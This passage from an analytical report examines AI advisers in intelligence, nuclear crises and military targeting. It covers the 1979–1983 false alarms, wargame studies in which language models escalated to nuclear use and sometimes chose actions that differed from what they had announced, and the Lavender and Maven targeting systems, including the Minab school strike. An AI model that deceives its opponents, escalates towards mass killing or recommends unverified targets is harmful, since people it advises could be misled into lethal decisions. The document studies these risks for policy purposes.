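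Betts was therefore sceptical that reorganising the agencies would prevent failures, since most remedies create problems of their own. If analysts assume the worst, for instance, they raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore their warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised for an attack that did not come. Military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and being right probably made it more convincing when it said the same in October. Betts concluded that governments should improve intelligence where they can but also need some "tolerance for disaster".

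If Betts is right, a more accurate AI adviser would prevent fewer disasters than expected, because leaders could still reject advice they did not want to hear. This resistance might also protect them from some bad advice, though probably not from advice that supported a policy they already favoured.

### What carries over to AI advisers

An AI adviser could make many of the mistakes in these cases. One estimate supplied arguments for Congress, the president's staff and the UN speech, and an AI assessment read by several departments could have the same reach. Software that condenses a long report could drop the words "we assess", as officials did in 2002. If other software then used the summary as evidence, the original doubt might never reappear.

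Pressure to agree could also affect AI. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre told the WMD Commission that managers had rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus on Iraq. A model has no career incentives, but its developers could train it on past assessments that share one assumption, or adjust it until its customers are satisfied. It might then reproduce the consensus without being instructed to.

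Leaders could also use an AI adviser to avoid blame. Erskine and Miller warn that people who wrongly think of a machine as a responsible agent may let its users "off the moral hook". Hanyok cites an earlier NSA historian who suggested that the agency's certainty about the Tonkin attack let Johnson shift responsibility to the experts.

AI could make some of these failures less likely. The NSA's watch centre in 1964 had perhaps fewer than ten people, some of them inexperienced linguists, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours. Software that read every intercept might have connected the report about towing with the original warning within minutes. But faster advice could encourage faster decisions, and Johnson approved the strikes less than three hours after the supposed battle.

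Giving several agencies the same model would remove a safeguard that existed in both American cases. In 1964 two listening posts interpreted one message differently, and the Navy's reading was much closer to the truth. In 2002 the Department of Energy correctly doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium. Neither disagreement prevented the mistake, but both gave decision-makers a chance to notice it.

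Good records could help with errors like the fabricated report that stayed in circulation. If a system stored the sources behind each output, it could automatically flag every assessment that relied on a report its agency had withdrawn. Such records would also have helped Hanyok, who could not find the original Vietnamese text of the merged translation. But they would not necessarily show why a model gave one source more weight than another, and they would help only if somebody consulted them. Before the invasion, for example, the CIA already had messages in writing about Curveball's problems.

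These cases are famous because they preceded wars, so they alone can't show how often leaders follow advice or how often it changes their decisions. Governments rarely hold a public inquiry into a false warning that their leaders ignored, and far fewer people have heard of the September 1964 incident than of the one in August. A collection of famous failures will therefore exaggerate how often wrong advice leads to war. Other failures may be missing because nobody discovered them, as can happen after a pre-emptive strike.

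The illustrative comparison breaks even when one in 200 wrong warnings changes a government's decision. Nobody knows whether the real rate is higher, because nobody has counted all the wrong warnings that governments have received, including the ones they ignored.

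## False alarms and AI advice in nuclear crises

Missile warning is one of the few fields with a count of wrong warnings that leaders did not act on. In 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that over 18 months the American warning network had produced about 150 false signs of attack serious enough to evaluate. A handful led commanders to raise their forces' readiness, and none led to a launch.

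Missile-warning networks are advisory systems, because a person must order any launch. Their mistakes could do more harm than those of any other advisory system. A leader who believed that missiles were on their way would have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before they landed.

### The tape, the chip and the clouds

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a training scenario had got into the computers running the live warning system. Duty officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have picked up a real attack, and none had detected a launch. Within about six minutes the officers had concluded that the alarm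 was false. By then fighter jets had taken off, and the plane built for the president to command a nuclear war had taken off without him.

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, command posts that should have received the same data saw different attacks, and NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was turning some of those zeros into twos.

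According to Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, during one false alarm to report 220 incoming missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other sensors had detected nothing. Gates blamed the training tape, but the alarm caused by the tape came in mid-morning in Washington, when Brzezinski would probably have been awake. The 2s in the reported missile counts also fit the faulty chip better.

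The Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and its computer gave the warning the highest level of reliability. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

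At least one false alarm reached a head of state. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile fired from a submarine, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. After a few minutes they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

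The American officers had better grounds for doubt than Petrov did because they could compare the screens with instruments that the tape and the chip had not affected. Petrov relied mainly on a theory of how the enemy would attack, much as Israeli intelligence did in 1973. His theory happened to be right, but if the United States had planned to begin a war by firing a few missiles at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a correct warning.

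People also acted on several of these warnings. They often took precautions, such as starting aircraft engines, but never launched missiles. One would hope for this pattern, since a commander can recall a plane but not a missile. However, an adversary may see precautions as preparation for an attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter within days of the 1979 alarm to complain about the danger.

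### RYaN

The Soviet Union also tried to detect an attack long before any launch. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals looked for signs that governments were preparing for war, such as lights left on in ministries at night or blood drives.

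The KGB also used a computer model. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into one figure for Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB reasoned that a weaker Soviet Union might tempt the United States to strike first. Soviet leaders considered 60 to 70% safe and anything below 40% dangerous. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45%.

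The human reporting that fed RYaN's computer was poor. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated the reports as confirmation. Dozens of officers worked from one checklist that Moscow had drawn up because it feared an attack, so their reports could add little evidence that the fear was justified.

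In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The advisory board thought his advice was lucky, because he did not know how worried Soviet leaders might be. The historian Simon Miles has argued that those leaders never seriously expected an attack during the exercise. If Miles is right, RYaN's warnings had little influence on the people who received them.

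RYaN is closer than the satellites to the AI forecasting tools that governments are now testing. Officers could disprove the 1979 alarm in minutes by checking whether radar had detected anything, but no instrument could show that NATO did not intend to attack, so a false warning about intent can last for years.

### What decades without a nuclear war can show

In these cases, false warnings reached national command centres and, in 1995, a president, but each time people caught the mistake before anyone launched a weapon.

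Human checks succeeded in five serious false alarms (the tape, the two chip failures, the satellite alarm and the Norwegian rocket), but five cases are too few to show how reliable such checks are. If the checks failed in one alarm out of five, the chance of five successes in a row would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even with a failure rate of 45%, the chance would be about 5%.

The Senate's 150 cases look more reassuring, since a failure rate above 2% would probably have produced at least one disaster among them. But officers dismissed most of those signs easily, and their success with easy cases is weak evidence of how they would handle hard ones. The failure rate would also have to be far below 2% to make such a system safer than a weapon. The illustrative strategic adviser and autonomous weapon do equal harm if one wrong warning in 200 leads to a war that kills 100,000 people. If the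 war killed 100 million instead, the break-even rate would be one in 200,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than that would take about 600,000 false alarms without a launch.

The record is also biased. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that the apparent strength of the taboo against nuclear weapons may reflect "survivorship bias", because we can only observe crises that ended without their use. The same applies to false alarms, because if one had caused an all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. Historians will therefore tend to find that the checks always worked, whether they were reliable or lucky. The bias is only partial, since many people would survive a limited nuclear exchange and could study how it began.

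The way the checks worked is therefore more informative than their success rate. In 1979 and 1980, officers had instruments unaffected by the fault, people who could read them, and a few minutes to check. AI could weaken each of these protections. In June 1980, for example, officers became suspicious because their screens conflicted, and software that merged those screens into one summary might have hidden the conflict. But software that automatically compared every sensor might have identified the fault in seconds.

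### How language models behave in simulated crises

Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

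At least one model reached or passed the level of "limited nuclear use" in 95% of the games. This figure somewhat overstates how often models launched nuclear strikes, because two of the levels above it are only threats. Payne mentions three times when a model threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a drastic but lesser action, which the simulation escalated under a rule that imitates accidents.

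Eight of the options were concessions, the smallest of them purely symbolic. No model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

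The design of the game is a simpler explanation. A model gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. The instructions also discouraged retreat. In one scenario, the models read that looking weak would cause allies to defect, and in another that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A human player who wanted to win might not have conceded much either.

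But the rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently under them. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never went further. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of which described a threat to the country's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

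In the scenario closest to a false alarm, each leader was told, before either had acted, that the other was preparing a nuclear first strike. Claude responded much as Petrov had. It wrote that acting on "potentially flawed intelligence" could start the war it was trying to prevent, and its first move was to return its forces to their original positions. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn, after its opponent had issued a final nuclear warning three times in a row.

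Models seem far more restrained when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state in 151 expert-written scenarios. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered a choice between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

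Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what the two studies count. Payne counts games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model chose nuclear use in 1% of its decisions, independently each time, about 27% of games that long would include it at least once. At 2%, about 47% would. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way each side's escalation provoked the other. The calculation also suggests that a low rate per answer could understate the risk from an adviser that officials consult every few hours during a long crisis.

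The models' advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might differ. Consistent advice was not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

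Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences to the prompt. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states have policies of making nuclear threats early. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most eight percentage points and had no significant effect on most models.

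Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only nuclear power in a two-country contest. Each test presents the same nine rounds of escalation and asks the model to recommend the final move, so only the language differs. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

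In earlier experiments, models tended to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

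*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found large differences between models in conventional targeting as well. Across 90 simulated crises, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians in later turns than in early ones. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

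### From simulated leaders to real advisers

In Payne's, Rivera's and Drinkall's simulations, the models were acting systems that made the decisions themselves, so uptake and counterfactual influence were both 1 by design. A real adviser would answer to a leader who might find its advice absurd. These experiments therefore don't show that AI advice will cause a nuclear war.

The experiments with models as advisers do not measure those two factors either, because nobody received the advice. The benchmark has no error rate, since its questions have no agreed right answers. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so it is unclear whether a model that recommends nuclear threats 20% of the time is more aggressive than the staff it might assist. They leave it to future research to find out whether models' tendencies change people's decisions.

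Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give experienced officials a crisis that includes a false warning, show a randomly chosen half a model's recommendation, and compare how often each group escalates. The difference would estimate uptake multiplied by counterfactual influence. The closest evidence so far comes from the West Point cadets, whose task had far lower stakes and a clear right answer.

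Until someone runs an experiment like this, AI advice to make a nuclear threat is probably more worrying than advice to launch a strike. Leaders have strong reasons to reject advice to strike, and models rarely give it. Models often recommend threats, which can look moderate beside a strike. Jensen and colleagues fear that tools which readily offer such threats could make them seem normal. In Payne's games, opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and other nuclear actions. Advice that doesn't seem reckless could therefore start a sequence of events that ends badly, though human opponents might be easier to deter than Payne's models.

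The models' varied behaviour also makes it hard to generalise about "AI advice". A government that tested one model in English, without a deadline, could find it cautious and then see it behave differently in a real emergency. The results apply only to particular versions, and developers have already replaced all three models that Payne tested.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised to keep people in charge of any decision to use them. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The pledges differ in how much of the decision they cover, which matters a great deal for advisory systems.

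The narrower kind of promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Lima in November 2024, the two affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. This rules out an automatic retaliation system, but it does not limit what software may tell the person who decides. A government could have an AI model do the work of every officer who checked the radars in 1979 and still keep the promise, as long as the president gave the order.

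The broader kind also covers the steps that lead up to the decision. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also included the commitment in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the version other states endorsed that November left it out.

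The broader wording would protect checks like those of 1979, but it is vague. It cannot mean that warning systems must avoid automation, because they have depended on computers for decades. It also leaves unclear which actions are "critical". The wording probably covers an analysis of satellite data, but it is less clear whether it covers a language model that summarises 50 intelligence reports for the national security adviser. And a human can be in the loop without being able to catch a mistake, as the badly trained Patriot crews showed. A more useful pledge might require someone with access to the original sensor data, and time to examine it, to confirm any warning before it reaches the president.

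The autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China did not settle this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such channels could help with false alarms, because a government that saw bombers starting their engines could ask why.

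After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima statement in that it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But it concerns human involvement in decisions and machines that act alone, not the quality of the advice people receive. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

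Governments may also have a motive to weaken such pledges. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. To gain this advantage, a state would have to give up the decision itself. Handing AI the analysis that precedes the decision would bring speed instead, and the narrower pledges would allow it.

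## AI target recommendation in Gaza and Iran

Nobody has shown that an AI adviser started a war, but Israel's military used AI to recommend targets in Gaza from October 2023, and the US military did so in Iran from February 2026. Of all advisory AI systems, these have the closest ties to deaths so far. Both militaries say that people decided what to attack, which makes the systems advisers. It is much less clear how many people died because of the advice.

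### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, such as a house that militants might use as a command post, and Lavender recommends people. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

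According to these officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software searched for similar patterns in the data that Israel collects on almost everyone in Gaza, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone scoring above a threshold that officers chose became a potential target. Early in the war, the number of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000.

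The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. About two weeks into the war, the army let staff adopt the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program alerted the military when a listed man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

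If these figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check of the target's sex would have missed almost every wrongly listed man, so uptake for those errors would have been close to one. But the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the error rate may have changed. Officers told Abraham that the threshold changed during the war, and a lower threshold adds people the software rates as less likely to be militants. The officers also disagreed about who counted as a militant, and one objected that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry.

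The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to The Guardian in 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

The size of the list, the error rate and the 20-second review time all come from the testimony of six people with first-hand experience. Their accounts are good evidence that something like this happened in their units, but nobody has published the list, the sample or a log of review times. The officers may also have described the worst weeks of the war rather than usual practice.

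Public statements and recordings support a narrower set of facts. The military described Gospel on its website in 2023 as a tool for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during fighting in May 2021, while analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. In a recorded lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning in 2021 to find militants who resembled known ones. That account is hard to reconcile with the denial that any system predicts who is a militant, although the officer was discussing an earlier round of fighting and stressed that people made the decisions.

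Even if Abraham's sources are right about everything, the software's mistakes may have caused only a minority of the civilian deaths. Two of the sources said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The military says it judges each strike individually. If the software correctly identifies a junior militant and the strike also kills 15 of his neighbours, the expected-harm formula counts no wrong output. At that rate, 1,000 such strikes would kill 15,000 civilians. People decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and the software gave them more targets to apply that decision to.

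### The Maven Smart System

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. As Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it brings satellite images, radar data and reports from human sources into one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of attacking them, taking into account the fuel and munitions each would need. This can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. Maven therefore covers the first three stages of a decision and leaves the fourth to people and their weapons.

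Language models also make it possible to process a lot of text quickly. According to Albergotti, Maven uses models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise relevant documents. People who know Palantir's plans expect the models to do more of the planning, for example by suggesting strategies.

Published accounts differ on how much the models already do. Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that they were far from being able to make targeting decisions, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Both could be true if Claude summarised documents and another part of Maven turned the results into recommendations, but neither account explains the software in enough detail to tell.

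*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed Maven had a large role and said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets analysts had already chosen before the war, which we would need to know to judge how much Maven changed.

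The only public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current system may be much better. The figures also measure whether software can recognise an object in an image, whereas the worst known targeting mistake of the Iran war was about what a building was used for.

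### How a school became a target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission has published its findings on the strike, but the Pentagon has not, so most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

The first step was a change in the site's use. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite images of walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, all of which had appeared years before the attack.

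An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, the tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

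The old classification therefore remained in the record, even though staff reviewed the building several times. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old. Staff could have found the school by checking other sources, since Reuters later found it in Iranian business listings.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day of the war, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission that Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

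The military had other chances to notice the mistake. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something looks odd. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this one or requested the image comparison.

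The last step was the strike, which YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) describes as two hits on the school, a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile and suggests that the weapon worked as designed.

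According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. This may be compatible with the account of the outdated record, because someone who believed the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would have had little reason to doubt that a commander was there.

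The mission judged that the United States acted recklessly, not just negligently, in failing to check. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The UN mission's death toll for Minab is 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes. Gulf News reports at least 178 deaths across the mission's two cases, including 22 in a separate strike in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the local prosecutor's count given in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Other counts are higher. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14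 adults), according to Egypt Independent, but Gulf News cites state media for a total of 168. In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting.

Even the lowest count is about 31 times the five deaths per wrong strike assumed in the illustrative comparison of an autonomous weapon and a target adviser. Most wrong strikes presumably kill far fewer people, but a strike on one mistaken target can do great harm without starting a war.

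### Human error or reliance on AI?

Many critics blamed AI immediately after the strike. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources described several failures, including heavy reliance on AI.

| | Albergotti, March 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original error** | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add them to the database | The targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility |
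| **How the site became a target** | Probably through a list that the military had compiled over decades | Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day |
| **Why nobody stopped the strike** | Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target | Staff had less time, some trusted Maven too much, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site |
| **Role of AI** | AI would probably not have made this mistake | Reliance on AI was one of several failures |

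In both accounts, the first error came from people and their database, and the accounts differ mainly on what happened next. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this because they took part in the inquiry, whereas much of Albergotti's account describes what the military would normally have done. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published the findings that would confirm or correct what they said.

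Maven could have given bad advice even though it did not create the bad record. A recommendation to attack a school is wrong whether the fault lies in the model or its data, so it counts towards the system's error rate. But engineers need to know where the fault lies to decide what to repair. A more accurate image-recognition model would not have helped if nobody had used it to check the record.

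It is also unclear whether Maven's recommendation changed what happened. If planners would have attacked every listed IRGC site on the first day anyway, Maven made almost no difference to this strike. If they could have prepared only a few hundred targets without it, they might have left the school for later, and someone might have noticed the playground. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, Maven was an adviser, but it is still unclear whether that person would have chosen the school without it.

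If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender probably influenced who became a target more than the software used in Iran did. The Minab compound was a fixed site that American analysts had known about for years. Lavender flagged thousands of individuals, including many junior militants whom the Israeli army would previously have considered too unimportant to investigate individually. Without the software, Israeli analysts might never have listed most of those people.

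The reviewers may have missed the error because they had the same old record as Maven. Their agreement was little evidence that the site was military, as with two AI models that share an error. Approval from another officer would have added little protection unless that officer had newer information.

The Minab case strongly supports the argument that errors in the information behind a strike can kill people even when the weapon works as intended. An error made years earlier led to a strike in which a missile hit its intended target and killed more than 150 people. Better safeguards on the missile would not have saved them. But the case is weaker evidence that AI advice is especially dangerous, because it isn't clear that AI made the original error, and better AI might have caught it. A planner using a paper map and the same outdated classification could have attacked the same school.

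### More strikes in less time

AI's clearest effect in both wars was to let militaries produce targets faster. Kochavi's figures, 100 targets a day instead of 50 a year, imply a 730-fold increase. In early November 2023, about four weeks into the Gaza war, the Israeli military announced that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets, or over 400 a day. Software did not find all of these by itself, and a larger staff and a much larger war would also have raised the number. Kochavi's comparison has the same weakness because it compares a day of fighting with years that were mostly quieter.

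If the error rate stays the same, more targets mean more mistakes, as in the expected-harm formula. A military could avoid this by using the time it saves to check targets, but it would need enough analysts. The United States would have needed 125 analysts working eight hours each to spend one hour verifying each of the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran.

Few people may have been available to check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of Project Maven, the programme that Maven grew out of. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. AI therefore let the military propose more targets after it had lost some of its ability to check them. Shanahan did not consider this an excuse, and said a command must always verify its intelligence.

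The speed of the campaign removed some chances to catch the error, but lack of time does not fully explain what happened in Minab. The analyst's note was about seven years old, and several slower reviews before the war had failed to correct the record. An extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image or search for the site online.

Faster targeting can also reduce harm, for instance by letting a military find a missile launcher before it fires on a city. Albergotti compares military AI to driverless cars, which can cause terrible accidents but have fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. But driverless cars mostly replace journeys people would have made anyway, while AI can lead a military to carry out strikes it would not otherwise have attempted. Albergotti acknowledges this difference and warns that automation could make deadly errors "at scale".

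The Pentagon has not published the figures that would show whether Maven caused net harm in Iran, such as how many of the 3,000 targets were wrong. One terrible mistake among thousands of targets could reflect a low error rate, or journalists and the UN may have found that mistake because so many children died, and missed others.

### Using AI to check targets

Politicians have mostly asked about human control of AI and the unpublished investigation into the Iran school strike. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the military had used AI in Iran. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said the review then needed more time because the failures went back years. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings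 from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the findings released.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, but the Pentagon had not announced one by 23 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

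Central Command had meanwhile decided to use more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

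Using software to check target records is a reasonable response to the error in Minab. Software can compare thousands of official records with recent images, maps and business listings, which no team of analysts could do by hand on the first day of a war. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. This would help because the information comes from outside the military's database.

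But reviewers who come to trust the automated check may be more likely to miss a school that is not on any map. An enemy could also list military buildings online as clinics or schools so that the check wrongly flags them.

The new version of Maven still cannot correct the military's official database. When it flags a building, someone must investigate and update the record, or planners will see the old classification the next time they use the database. An analyst correctly warned the military about the school in a 2019 note, but the warning did not prevent the strike.

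## Errors in civil decision support compared with machines that injure

Courts and public inquiries have examined several civil failures far more thoroughly than anyone has examined Maven or Lavender. Their findings can help test the plausible idea that wrong advice harms more people and continues for longer than errors by machines that injure people, which are stopped sooner because the deaths they cause are more visible.

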